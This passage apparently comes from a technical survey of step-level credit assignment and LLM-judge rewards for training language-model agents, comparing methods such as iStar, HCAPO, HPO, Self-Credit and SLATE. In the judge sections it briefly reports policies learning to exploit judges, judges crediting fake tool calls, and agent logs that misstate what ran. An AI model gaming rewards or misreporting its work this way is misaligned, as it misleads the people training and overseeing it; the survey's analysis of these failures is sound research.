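| SCALE | 51.8 | 49.1 |
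| Without the reliability weight | 48.0 | 45.8 |
| Without the success credit | 46.3 | 44.0 |
| Without the success prediction | 43.3 | 39.9 |
| Success credit from the next change only | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Without the reward prediction | 29.8 | 20.2 |
| PPO | 36.3 | 26.7 |

The success prediction and the credit based on it together add 8 to 9 points, and the reliability weight adds 3 to 4. The full lead over PPO is larger but harder to interpret. Removing the success prediction should leave ordinary PPO, yet that version beat the PPO baseline by 7 points on one test and 13 on the other. Some other difference between the two setups probably explains the gap.

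### Learning step rewards from pairs of attempts

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, train a second language model to imitate the agent's better attempts more than its worse ones. They calculate the step rewards from that model's probabilities, rather than training a critic to predict a number. They call the method iStar, but used the name OPRL in an earlier version, *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

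The second model, $\pi_\phi$, usually starts as a copy of the policy. In each round the policy makes 8 attempts at each task, and the outcomes sort them into better attempts $\tau^+$ and worse ones $\tau^-$. The second model then trains on pairs of the two, using a multi-step version of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common way to train language models on preferences:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(\tau^+)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau^+)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(\tau^-)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau^-)}\right)\right]$$

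Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that made the attempts, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.05. The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of the agent's own responses, without the environment's replies. Its logarithm is therefore a sum over steps, and each step's share of that sum is its reward:

$$r_t = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

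If the old policy gives an action a probability of 0.2 and the second model gives it 0.4, the reward is $0.05 \times \ln 2$, or about +0.035. If the second model gives it 0.1, the reward is about −0.035. The loss is lower when the rewards in the better attempt add up to more than those in the worse one.

The second model learns without labels showing which steps mattered. When it is still identical to the policy, its first update raises the probability of every step in the better attempt and lowers that of every step in the worse one, much as GRPO would. Over many pairs, these changes tend to cancel out for actions that are equally common in both kinds of attempt, but not for actions typical of success. The second model carries over from one round to the next, so it can average over far more attempts than a single policy update does.

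The policy's advantage combines the outcome with the step reward:

$$A_t = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)} + \alpha\,\frac{r_t - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The first mean and standard deviation are computed over the group's outcomes, and the second pair over the step rewards from all of its attempts. With $\alpha = 1$, a good step in a failed attempt can still receive positive credit. For example, when one of 8 attempts succeeds, each failed attempt has an outcome advantage of −0.38, so a step whose reward is one standard deviation above average gets +0.62.

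### Results and ablations for implicit step rewards

Liu and colleagues tested iStar on WebShop and on VisualSokoban, an image version of Sokoban. They used RLOO, a close relative of GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others, as the underlying algorithm. PRIME is an earlier method that learns a reward for every token. The percentages of tasks solved by 7-billion-weight models, with the spread over three random seeds, were:

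| Training | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 14.1 |
| GRPO | 80.1 ± 1.7 | 85.6 ± 2.8 |
| RLOO | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
| PRIME | 81.5 ± 1.8 | — |
| GiGPO | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 85.9 ± 2.6 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |

If the spreads are standard deviations, the lead over GiGPO on WebShop is 2.4 points with a standard error of about 2.8, so chance could explain it. The 5.8-point lead on VisualSokoban is about 3.5 times its standard error. In that puzzle, a single bad push can make success impossible, so identifying the step that caused a failure matters more.

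The ablations used one seed:

| Version | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, outcome only | 76.6 | 85.9 |
| With the puzzle's own step rewards | — | 87.5 |
| Step rewards added to the outcome before calculating advantages | 81.3 | 88.3 |
| A learned reward for each token | 82.0 | 89.1 |
| A learned reward for each step (iStar) | 89.1 | 93.0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that token rewards are too fine-grained and add noise over long attempts. The ablation supports this, but the difference on WebShop is probably smaller than it suggests, because iStar's score with this seed was 2.6 points above its three-seed average.

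The method is also sensitive to its settings. On WebShop, the success rate was 89.1% with $\alpha = 1$, but 79.7% with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 78.1% with $\alpha = 2$. The two lower rates are close to the 76.6% from outcomes alone. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model lowered the rate from 89.1% to 82.8%.

Because iStar needs only a ranking of whole attempts, it also works where states almost never repeat, as in SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social situations such as negotiations. GPT-4o acts as the judge, rating from 0 to 10 how well the agent achieved its goal, so it supplies the outcome but not the step rewards. With Llama3.1-8B, iStar raised GRPO's score in the hard situations from 7.92 to 8.06 when the agent talked to a copy of itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. These gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points are improvements of about 2% and 7%, not the 14% and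 48% that the paper reports.

### Do implicit step rewards preserve the best policy?

A step reward can change which policy is best, for example if an agent can keep collecting it by going in circles. Potential-based shaping is a classic way to prevent this. It gives each situation a score and rewards each step with the change in score, so the rewards over an attempt add up to the last score minus the first. The 2025 version of the method includes a theorem that its step rewards have this property and leave the best policies unchanged.

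The theorem makes three assumptions. First, preferences between attempts follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the better attempt wins with a probability that depends on the difference in hidden quality. Second, the second model reaches the global minimum of its loss. Third, the old policy is the same as the current one. Under these assumptions, the rewards in an attempt add up to the attempt's hidden quality plus a constant that depends only on the task.

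These assumptions don't fit a pass-or-fail task well. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the worse attempt sometimes wins, but here a success always beats a failure. The loss therefore keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, and never reaches a minimum. The current policy also moves away from the old one during each update.

Even if the assumptions held, the theorem would concern the total reward over an attempt, which iStar doesn't maximize. It credits each action with only its own step reward, ignoring how the action affects later step rewards. It also subtracts the group's average from every step reward, which changes an attempt's total by an amount that depends on the attempt's length. Liu and colleagues leave the theorem out of the 2026 version and claim only that the loss corresponds to a preference model with a reward for each step. The evidence that the rewards are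 safe to optimize is therefore empirical.

### Asking the policy in hindsight

GraphHCA, the graph-based method described earlier, credits an action if it is more common in successful attempts than in attempts overall. It has to count actions in repeated states. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, replace the counting with the policy's own probabilities. Their method, HCAPO, adds the final state of a successful attempt to the prompt and measures how probable the model now finds each action it took:

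$$p_t = \left(\prod_j \pi_\theta(y_j \mid y_{<j}, h_t, s_{\text{final}})\right)^{1/(5|a_t|)}$$

The product runs over the $|a_t|$ tokens $y_j$ of the response, and $s_{\text{final}}$ is the final state. The exponent corrects for the response's length and pulls the values closer together. HCAPO divides $p_t$ by its average over the attempt and limits the result to between 0.8 and 1.2. It multiplies the discounted final reward by this ratio, $\rho_t$, to get $Q_t = \rho_t\,\gamma^{T-t} R$, where $T$ is the last step. It then standardizes $Q_t$ within the group and adds the result to GRPO's advantage. In successful attempts, it ignores negative corrections.

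The original theory divides by the action's probability without knowledge of the outcome, so its ratio isolates how much knowing the outcome changes that probability. HCAPO uses a different denominator, so its ratio can favor actions that are easy to predict for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

In an attempt with two one-token actions, a routine action might have a probability of 0.95 with or without the final state, so its true ratio is 1. A decisive action might rise from 0.3 to 0.6 given the final state, so its true ratio is 2. HCAPO compares $0.95^{1/5} = 0.99$ with $0.6^{1/5} = 0.90$ and gives the routine action a ratio of 1.05 and the decisive one 0.95. HCAPO also can't use hindsight to separate good steps from bad ones in a failed attempt, because a final reward of zero makes every $Q_t$ zero.

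With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO nevertheless solved 91.4% of household tasks and 73.8% of shopping tasks, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. Averaging each step's value with the next one's raised the household result to 96.9%, apparently because it passed credit back to preparatory actions such as walking to a room. The extra pass through the model took 8.3% of training time.

It is less clear that hindsight produced the gain. Over a 40-step attempt, the discount ranges from about 0.14 to 1, much more widely than the ratio. As Tan and colleagues increased the weight of the whole correction, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's household score rose steadily from 72.8% to 87.0%, but they didn't test the discount without the ratio. GiGPO uses the same discount, and its scores were close to HCAPO's, at 90.8% on household tasks and, in its better version, 75.2% on shopping tasks.

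### Comparing steps by meaning

Two search queries can mean the same thing in different words, but a method that treats them as unrelated actions can't combine the evidence about them. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) address this in *From Outcomes to Actions* with a method called Hindsight Policy Optimization (HPO). It uses a small language model to convert each step, together with its history, into a vector, so that steps with similar meanings have vectors that are close together.

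HPO compares two clouds of these vectors, one from all the policy's steps and one from steps in successful attempts. It looks for a score $v$ that separates them as much as possible:

$$\max_v\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{successful steps}}[v] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{all steps}}[v]\Big)$$

The scores of two steps may differ by no more than the distance between their vectors, so similar steps get similar scores. Under this limit, the largest possible gap between the two clouds' average scores is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that the points in one cloud must move to turn it into the other. Steps get high scores in regions where successes are relatively common. HPO standardizes each step's score and takes a weighted average of it and GRPO's advantage.

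Because $v$ is bounded, its variance is also at most a quarter of the squared diameter of the cloud. A ratio of probabilities has no such limit, since it can become huge when an action is rare. The bound makes the signal stable but not necessarily accurate, since it would hold even for a useless score. For example, if an encoder placed a correct command next to a subtly wrong one, the two would have to get similar scores.

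The successful steps can come from the current batch or from a fixed collection that the initial policy produced. The fixed collection still provides a signal when every attempt in a group fails. These are the results, in percent, for answering questions with a search engine (the average of seven question sets) and for the crafting game TextCraft:

| Training | Search, 3B | Search, 7B | TextCraft, 3B | TextCraft, 7B |
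|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 34.6 | 40.5 | 76 | 89 |
| GRPO | 34.7 | 39.5 | 81 | 87 |
| HPO, current batch | 37.5 | 44.1 | 84 | 93 |
| HPO, fixed collection | 39.2 | 43.9 | 86 | 93 |

Computing the step scores took about 2 seconds, or 0.8%, of each round. Jiang and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-weight model on the step scores alone. Its success rate rose steadily, and the final model was only slightly worse than one trained on outcomes. This is good evidence that the scores carry useful information, but the method still needs outcomes, since someone had to identify the successful attempts in the fixed collection.

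### Letting the agent cite its own steps

An agent on a long research task can run out of room for its history. One solution is to have it write a summary and continue from there. In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) require the agent to cite in its summary the earlier steps that supplied critical evidence, and those steps receive extra credit.

An agent could cite everything, so the method checks each citation against the other attempts at the task. Two searches match if they return largely the same documents. The method then multiplies the attempt's GRPO advantage at each cited step by a weight:

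- In a successful attempt, a cited step normally gets a weight above 1.
- The weight is higher still if at least two successful attempts cite a matching step and no failed one does.
- It drops back to 1 if a failed attempt also cites a matching step.
- In a failed attempt, a cited step gets a larger penalty if at least two failures cite a matching step and no success does. This penalty shrinks as training goes on.

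Steps without a citation keep their original advantage. The weights change the size of the credit but never its sign, so a wasted search in a successful attempt still gets positive credit, though less than a search the agent cited.

The main test used 83 difficult research questions from BrowseComp-Plus. SUPO trains the agent to write summaries without citations, and ECHO has it select steps to keep in its context and credits those steps in successful attempts. These are the percentages of correct answers over three seeds:

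| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| GRPO | 27.7 ± 2.4 | 33.3 ± 1.4 |
| GiGPO | 26.1 ± 1.7 | 38.2 ± 0.8 |
| SUPO | 32.1 ± 2.5 | 36.9 ± 4.6 |
| ECHO | 32.1 ± 3.0 | 41.4 ± 2.5 |
| Self-Credit | 40.6 ± 0.7 | 47.0 ± 2.1 |

SUPO is the most informative comparison because GRPO and GiGPO could not shorten their histories. Self-Credit beat SUPO by 8.5 and 10.1 points. However, there were so few questions that its 5.6-point lead over ECHO with the larger model amounts to fewer than five answers.

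The ablations show that the method depends on both the agent's citations and the comparison between attempts. When the method boosted every cited step in successful attempts without comparing attempts, the smaller model scored 28.9%, below SUPO's 32.1%. Applying the weights to all steps gave 27.7%, and applying them to randomly chosen steps gave 32.5%. Without the extra penalty for repeated failures, the model scored 26.5%, because it kept searching and didn't settle on an answer.

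Yin and colleagues also checked whether the citations pointed to searches that had found a document containing the answer. The larger model's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and unnecessary citations, was 59.7%, compared with 43.1% for citing every step and 32.8% for citing at random.

### How far the gains can be compared

The variation in GRPO's scores from paper to paper affects these methods too. WebShop with a 7-billion-weight model is the most common test. These are the percentages of tasks solved, as reported for each method:

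| Method | GRPO | GiGPO | Method | Gain over GRPO | Gain over GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphHCA | 75.4 | 82.0 | 82.4 | 7.0 | 0.4 |
| HCAPO | 66.1 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| iStar | 80.1 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| SCALE | 66.1 | 72.8 | 83.8 | 17.7 | 11.0 |

The GRPO agent in the iStar experiments outperformed HCAPO's agent by more than 6 points. A ranking of the methods by final score would therefore partly reflect differences in their training setups. Liu and colleagues trained for 200 updates and reported the best score on the validation tasks, while Tan and colleagues trained for 150 updates.

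Tan and colleagues took their baseline figures from earlier papers. SCALE's PPO and GRPO figures on household and shopping tasks match those of Feng and colleagues to the decimal for both model sizes, which suggests that they were copied too. SCALE's 17.7-point gain may therefore partly reflect differences in setup. The iStar comparison is better controlled because all its methods shared the same training configuration. Its gain over GiGPO is within the noise.

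Methods trained for the same number of updates can use different amounts of computation. HPO adds under 1% to each round, while iStar trains a second model as large as the policy. Liu and colleagues therefore also plot performance against GPU hours, and iStar stays ahead.

The HCAPO and HPO search experiments both used 7-billion-parameter models and the same seven question sets. Tan and colleagues report an average of 48.3% for HCAPO, but their seven scores average 47.3%, almost the same as GiGPO's 47.2%. HPO's average is 44.1%. All of HCAPO's lead over HPO comes from one set, Bamboogle, where HCAPO scored 69.0% and HPO 40.8%. On the other six sets, HPO is slightly ahead on average, 44.6% to 43.7%. Such a large difference on one set suggests that the two groups tested their agents differently.

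Most of this evidence also comes from short attempts. Tan and colleagues stopped the agent after 15 steps on WebShop and after 4 on search questions, and SCALE's tool-use tests allowed 10. Only the BrowseComp-Plus test, where Self-Credit's agents took 38 to 39 steps on average, came close to the length of a typical software repair.

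## Having a language model score each step

The methods described so far assign credit based on final outcomes, so they need a reliable check of the result and at least a few successes. A developer can avoid both requirements by prompting a language model to judge every step from the first round of training, but some of its scores will be wrong.

### When a judge is worth adding

If a program can check a step, the developer should use the program rather than a language model judge. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that operate graphical interfaces, where the usual reward is a single 0 or 1 after 50 to 200 steps. Even there, software can often confirm progress from a new web address or a completed database transaction.

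*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, describes the trade-off between unit tests, LLM judges and human experts. Unit tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. Judges are also easy to run at scale and can assess more of what the user wants, but a model in training can learn to exploit them. Human experts have neither weakness, but they can't review as many attempts as training requires.

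The other reason to add a judge is that the agent rarely succeeds, since a judge can rank steps even when every attempt in a group fails. If the agent already succeeds on a fair share of its tasks, comparing attempts instead takes much less compute. GiGPO and GraphHCA add well under 1% to the time of a training round, whereas scoring every step in 8 attempts of 40 steps each takes 320 judge calls per task.

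### What the judge sees

A judge needs at least the task and the step, and usually the history. Processing the history takes a lot of compute. For an attempt with 64 steps and 131,000 tokens, judging every step with its full history means reading about 4 million tokens, unless the system can reuse its earlier processing.

If the judge also sees the environment's reply, it can score what the step did, not just what the agent intended. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores each action together with the reply, such as an error message or a changed screen.

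This evidence should come from the environment rather than the agent's account of its work. *OmniStepBench* (2026) reports 143 cases in which a judge gave credit that the record of the attempt didn't support. The most common cases involved agents stuck in loops. In others, the judge accepted text that only looked like a tool call. A second judge found these cases among scores that fixed rules had flagged, so the count isn't an error rate. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a logged summary can also differ from what ran, so a reward based on it can credit work the agent never did.

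Giving the judge a reference solution can help. For judging tool use, *AWPO* (2025) provides reference reasoning and tool calls. *The Verification Horizon* measured the effect on a related problem, judging whether a coding task's tests matched its instructions. Adding the correct repair to the judge's prompt raised its F1 score from 78.7% to 81.2%, but its F1 score for judging whether the instructions were clear fell from 92.3% to 90.8%.

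### One call per step or one per attempt

A judge can also score all the steps of a finished attempt in one call. In *SCOPE-RL* (2026), which concerns mathematics, the judge receives the correct answer and the whole solution and labels each step as useful, mechanical, redundant, an error or an unnecessary reversal of a correct step. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead gives the judge a list of good moves and mistakes, and the judge reports whether each one occurs and at which step.

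Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, don't ask for step scores at all. Their judge gives a single verdict on whether an answer meets a criterion, and the method calculates how strongly each token of the answer influenced that verdict. It then divides the reward among the tokens in proportion:

$$r_t = \alpha_t R, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(b_t/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(b_k/\tau)}$$

$R$ is the reward for the whole answer, $b_t$ is the estimated influence of token $t$, and $\tau$ controls how unevenly the method divides the reward. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 68.9 on research questions, compared with 65.9 when every token got the same credit. The method requires access to the judge's internal calculations. It identifies the words that influenced the judge's score, which may not be the ones that made the answer good. The experiments used single answers, not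 agents.

### Scores, comparisons and scales

Most step judges give absolute scores on a short scale. OpenClaw-RL uses −1, 0 and +1, while *AWPO* uses six fixed levels from 0 to 1. A short scale is easier to define but produces more ties, and a group of steps that all get the same score provides no step-level signal. The alternative is to ask the judge which of two pieces of work is better.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) compared both approaches while training a world model, which predicts how an environment will reply to an agent's action. The researchers tried three rewards:

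- **Open-ended scoring:** The judge rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. Where possible, a program also checked the prediction. The reward combined the judge's ratings and the program's checks in a ratio of 9 to 1, and training converged stably.
- **Pairwise preference:** The judge saw the real reply and chose which of two predictions was closer to it, one from the current model and one from the model before this training. Training converged slowly. When both predictions were plausible but worded differently, the judge's preference was unstable.
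- **"Could this be real?":** The judge decided whether a prediction could plausibly have come from a real environment. Training barely converged, mainly because the judge rejected too many good predictions. If a prediction is identical to the real reply, there is nothing to distinguish them, so the answer is noise.

This is evidence about predicting environments, not about an agent's success at tasks. A world model also has a recorded real reply for each prediction, while an agent's step usually has no single correct version. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pairwise judging either, because the scoring method used a finer scale and added program checks. The pairwise method compared the model with a fixed opponent, so as the model improves, it should win most comparisons and have little left to learn from them.

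### Adding the score to the outcome reward

OpenClaw-RL asks the judge for $m$ independent votes on each step and adds their average to the outcome reward $o$:

$$r_t = o + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i, \qquad v_i \in \{-1, 0, +1\}$$

In a successful attempt, a step with three positive votes scores 2, and a step with three negative votes scores 0. The method then compares steps at the same position, such as the fifth step of every attempt. This avoids searching for matching states, but by the fifth step the attempts may be in very different situations.

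Training with the judge raised the score from 0.19 to 0.25 for an agent that used tools to solve competition mathematics, and from 0.31 to 0.33 for one that operated a desktop computer. The first gain amounts to about two of the competition's 30 problems. The second was measured on tasks the agent had trained on. Running the judge also required extra hardware.

The weight of the judge's score can matter a great deal. Jiang and Ferraro (2026), in *SCRIBE*, varied it while training a 4-billion-weight model, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The outcome reward had the remaining weight. The results, in percent, were:

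| Weight of the judge's score | Tool use (BFCL-v4) | MATH500 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.0 | 89.1 | 43.3 |
| 0.1 | 33.3 | 92.1 | 51.7 |
| 0.3 | 51.3 | 95.8 | 63.3 |
| 0.5 | 36.1 | 91.0 | 51.7 |
| 0.7 | 29.9 | 82.7 | 33.4 |

Training with a weight of 0.7 made the model worse on all three tests. Performance peaks so sharply at 0.3 that the best weight may differ for another judge or task.

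A small weight on the judge's score also doesn't protect against the judge's errors when every attempt in a group fails. All the attempts then get the same outcome reward, so the judge alone determines their ranking. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the weight cancels out, and the advantages are the same with a weight of 0.1 as with 0.7.

### SLATE: judging several next steps from one history

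Samarinas, Chang and Zamani (2026), in *Truncated Step-Level Sampling with Process Rewards for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, combine these choices in SLATE, a method for agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Each step contains some reasoning and either a search query or a final answer, and the agent has at most 4 steps. At each one:

1. The policy writes 5 candidate next steps from the same history.
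2. The judge, Gemma3-27B, scores the reasoning and the query or answer separately as −1, 0 or +1. It explains each score before giving it, which the researchers found made the scores more consistent.
3. The algorithm adds up each candidate's scores, calculates advantages within the group of 5 using GRPO's formula, and trains the policy on all 5.
4. It picks one candidate at random, favoring those with high advantages. If the candidate contains a query, the search engine runs it and the results join the history.

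The judge scores the reasoning for relevance, clarity, specificity, progress and faithfulness to the history. Under its instructions, a query can be good without answering the whole question, but a redundant query is bad. The judge is given the correct answer when it scores a final answer. Answering at step $t$ also earns a bonus of $0.1 \times (4-t)/4$, to discourage unnecessary searches.

For example, the candidates at step 2 might get these values:

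| Candidate | Reasoning | Query or answer | Bonus | Total | Advantage | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific query | +1 | +1 | — | 2.00 | +1.01 | 40% |
| Vague query | +1 | 0 | — | 1.00 | +0.15 | 12% |
| Irrelevant query | 0 | −1 | — | −1.00 | −1.56 | 1% |
| Correct answer | +1 | +1 | 0.05 | 2.05 | +1.05 | 43% |
| Wrong answer | +1 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.66 | 4% |

Only the selected query runs, so SLATE never needs to restore the environment to an earlier state. But the judge has to score each query before it runs, without its results. SLATE also never passes the outcome back to earlier steps, so a query that looked vague but found the crucial document gets no extra credit when the agent later answers correctly.

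### SLATE's variance argument

Suppose the total reward $R$ of an attempt is the sum of its step rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_T$. GRPO credits each step with $R$ minus the group's average. For a group of $G$ attempts, this credit has a variance of $(1 - 1/G)\,\text{Var}(R)$. SLATE holds the history $h_t$ fixed, so only the reward for the next step varies. With $k$ candidates for that step, the variance of the credit is $(1 - 1/k)\,\text{Var}(r_t \mid h_t)$.

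If the step rewards are independent given the history and have equal variance $v$, then $\text{Var}(R)$ is at least $Tv$. With groups of equal size, the advantages in SLATE therefore have, on average, at most $1/T$ of the variance. For 4 steps, $v = 1$ and groups of 5, the variance falls from at least 3.2 to 0.8. Without independence and equal variance, the researchers prove only that SLATE's variance is no larger, provided that steps with higher rewards don't tend to lead to lower rewards later.

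Part of this reduction comes from leaving out later rewards, whose variation is partly noise and partly the step's real effect on what happens next. If a step changes the rewards the agent can get later, SLATE's policy update differs from GRPO's in its average direction as well as being less noisy.

The theorem also applies to advantages before the algorithm divides them by their standard deviation. SLATE divides them, so the advantages in every group with unequal rewards have a variance of 1, as in GRPO. The remaining benefit is that differences within a group come from a single step rather than the whole attempt.

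Samarinas and colleagues also calculate that SLATE could match GRPO's variance with $1/T$ as many generated tokens by sampling only $G/T$ candidates per step. Their experiments sampled 5 candidates per step, which takes about as many tokens as 5 complete attempts, plus up to 40 judge scores per question. A 40-step task would need up to 400 judge scores.

### SLATE's results

The main comparisons are with Search-R1, which rewards only a correct final answer, and StepSearch, which uses known relevant documents to reward searches that find new information. The scores are the average percentages of answers that exactly match the correct one, on all seven question sets and on the four that require combining several facts:

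| Method | 7B, all seven | 7B, several facts | 3B, all seven | 3B, several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.1 | 36.1 | 30.3 | 17.4 |
| StepSearch | — | 36.2 | — | 29.4 |
| SLATE | 46.1 | 40.1 | 39.6 | 32.4 |

SLATE's large gain over Search-R1 with the 3-billion-parameter model is partly due to a weak baseline. Search-R1 scored 8.8% on the Bamboogle questions, while Search-o1, which uses no training, scored 31.6%. On the harder questions, SLATE beat StepSearch by 3.0 points with the smaller model and 3.9 with the larger one, although the two were trained on different questions.

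HPO and HCAPO use no judge and reached similar averages in their own search experiments, so these results don't show that a judge is necessary for search.

The ablations used the larger model and the four harder question sets:

| Version | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| SLATE | 40.1 |
| Complete attempts instead of shared histories | 39.0 |
| Shared histories without judge scores | 37.7 |
| Shared histories with a reward for the final answer only | 36.8 |

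The judge added 2.4 points, while the shared histories, which the variance argument concerns, added only 1.1. That 1.1-point gain could be due to chance, since the paper describes the last two versions almost identically, yet their scores differ by 0.9 points. Using 3 candidates per step gave 39.3% and using 7 gave 39.9%, so going beyond 3 helped little.

### Prompted judges and trained reward models

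A developer can also train a reward model for the task, if outcomes are available to train it on. *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared this with prompting a judge. The policy made 5 attempts at each task, and each method chose one of them. All the models were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights.

The best reward model, called "explicit", learned to predict the average reward of many continuations from each situation. The "implicit" one learned from final outcomes and derived its step rewards from probabilities, much as iStar does. The average scores for success or progress, in percent, were:

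| Method of choosing | Nine tasks, original policy | WebShop, trained policy | ALFWorld, trained policy | SciWorld, trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No choice (one attempt) | 52.7 | 61.4 | 71.6 | 66.6 |
| Prompted judge | 52.1 | 60.5 | 64.9 | 62.3 |
| Implicit reward model | 54.7 | 66.4 | 94.8 | 70.6 |
| Explicit reward model | 61.5 | 71.0 | 94.8 | 76.1 |

Choosing among 5 candidates with the judge was slightly worse than making a single attempt. The judge may still have chosen at least as well as chance, because the single attempt always used the most likely next token, while the candidates were sampled with some randomness and may have been worse on average. The judge did well on some simpler tasks. On questions that required looking up information with tools, choosing with the judge scored 83.1%, compared with 82.1% for the explicit reward model and 76.1% for a single attempt.

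The experiment tested selection among finished attempts, not step scores used in training, and its judge was small by current standards. The results are a reason to test a small judge before relying on it, but they do not show that trained reward models are always better. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which has human labels for the steps of about 1,000 tool-using attempts, can be used to test a step judge.

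### What developers report using

Technical reports on open-weight models emphasize outcomes more than research papers on step rewards do. According to *GLM-5*, the developers trained the agents of the previous model, GLM-4.5, with outcome supervision and repeated training on the model's own outputs. For GLM-5, they switched to asynchronous training, described earlier, to suit longer tasks.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* describes a research agent that also learned from outcome rewards. In successful attempts, earlier steps receive a smaller share of the reward, which favors shorter solutions. The same company's *Kimi K2* (2025) combines checkable rewards with a rubric that the model uses to judge its own outputs.

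*The Verification Horizon* is more specific about where the Qwen team uses judges:

- **Software repair:** Tests supply the reward. Before training, a judge removes tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests.
- **Web interfaces:** A judge scores the result with a rubric. One version of the judge operates the finished page in a live browser.
- **Long coding tasks:** An evaluating agent inspects the finished code over several rounds, and the team uses its assessments to select training data.

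The judges in these descriptions assess tasks or finished work, not individual steps. This avoids a judge call at every step, but other methods then have to handle credit assignment.

### How a judge can contradict itself

Even with a fixed prompt, a judge may apply different standards to different steps. Jiang and Ferraro give as examples a judge that overlooks a flawed step because the final answer is right and one that penalizes a sound step for a harmless syntax error. Both mistakes can happen in the same attempt.

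Suppose an agent has to calculate the cost of 12 batteries. At step 3 it looks up the price and takes the price of a four-pack for the price of one battery. At step 5 it confuses packs with batteries and orders 3 units instead of 12. The two mistakes cancel out, so the total is correct. The judge reads the correct total and gives step 3 a score of +1.

At step 6 the agent writes the right formula for adding tax but leaves out a closing bracket. The interpreter reports an error, and the agent fixes it in the next step. The judge sees the error message and gives step 6 a score of −1.

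With OpenClaw-RL's formula, the misread price gets a reward of 2 and the correct tax calculation gets 0. The judge gave a real mistake a high score because of the outcome, then penalized a trivial one that didn't affect the outcome. An instruction to "score the quality of this step" allows both standards. Hiding the final answer could prevent the first error but not the second, and it would remove evidence that helps the judge in other cases. Jiang and Ferraro present their examples as illustrations and don't measure how often such contradictions occur.

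## Measuring how consistent the judge is

A developer can measure a judge's inconsistency before training by having it score each attempt several times. Variation in the scores for a single attempt is noise, while a reliable difference between two attempts' scores is a signal that training can use. A judge whose scores vary by a point can still separate attempts that are five points apart, but not attempts that are half a point apart, so the developer needs to measure both the noise and the differences between attempts.

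### Scoring the same work repeatedly

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe a test of this kind. They trained Thomson Reuters' model for legal, tax and journalistic work, partly on judges' scores. The procedure is:

1. Choose a fixed sample of tasks and have the policy make several attempts at each.
2. Have the judge score every attempt several times, in separate calls with the settings that training will use.
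3. Calculate the variance of each attempt's scores. The average of these variances is the noise.
4. Calculate the variance of the mean scores of the attempts at each task, and subtract the noise that remains in those means. The average over tasks is the signal.
5. Divide the signal by the noise.

With $J$ scorings of each attempt and mean scores $\bar r_1, \ldots, \bar r_N$ for the $N$ attempts at a task, the fourth step is:

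$$\text{signal} = \text{Var}(\bar r_1, \ldots, \bar r_N) - \frac{\text{noise}}{J}$$

The subtraction is necessary because even a judge that scores at random gives different attempts slightly different mean scores. Chen and colleagues get the same result by subtracting the noise from the spread of single scores instead.

The comparison has to stay within a task because GRPO subtracts each group's average score. If a judge gives 9s on one task and 3s on another, this subtraction removes the difference. When the judge scores steps, the developer should also group them as the training algorithm does, for example by comparing candidate next steps from the same history.

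The test needs few judge calls compared with training. Scoring 8 attempts at each of 50 tasks, with 4 scores per attempt, takes 1,600 calls. Judging every step during training takes 320 calls per task, so it uses 1,600 calls on only 5 tasks.

### A worked example

Suppose the coding agent makes four attempts at a task, and the judge scores each one three times on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Attempt | Scoring 1 | Scoring 2 | Scoring 3 | Mean | Variance |
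|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The noise is the average of the four variances, 1.5. The means have a variance of 2.67, but each mean comes from only three scorings, so 1.5/3 = 0.5 of that variance is noise, which leaves a signal of 2.17. The ratio of signal to noise is 2.17/1.5, or 1.44, if it compares variances, and 1.20 if it compares standard deviations, as Chen and colleagues' version does. A value near 1 means the signal and the noise are about the same size.

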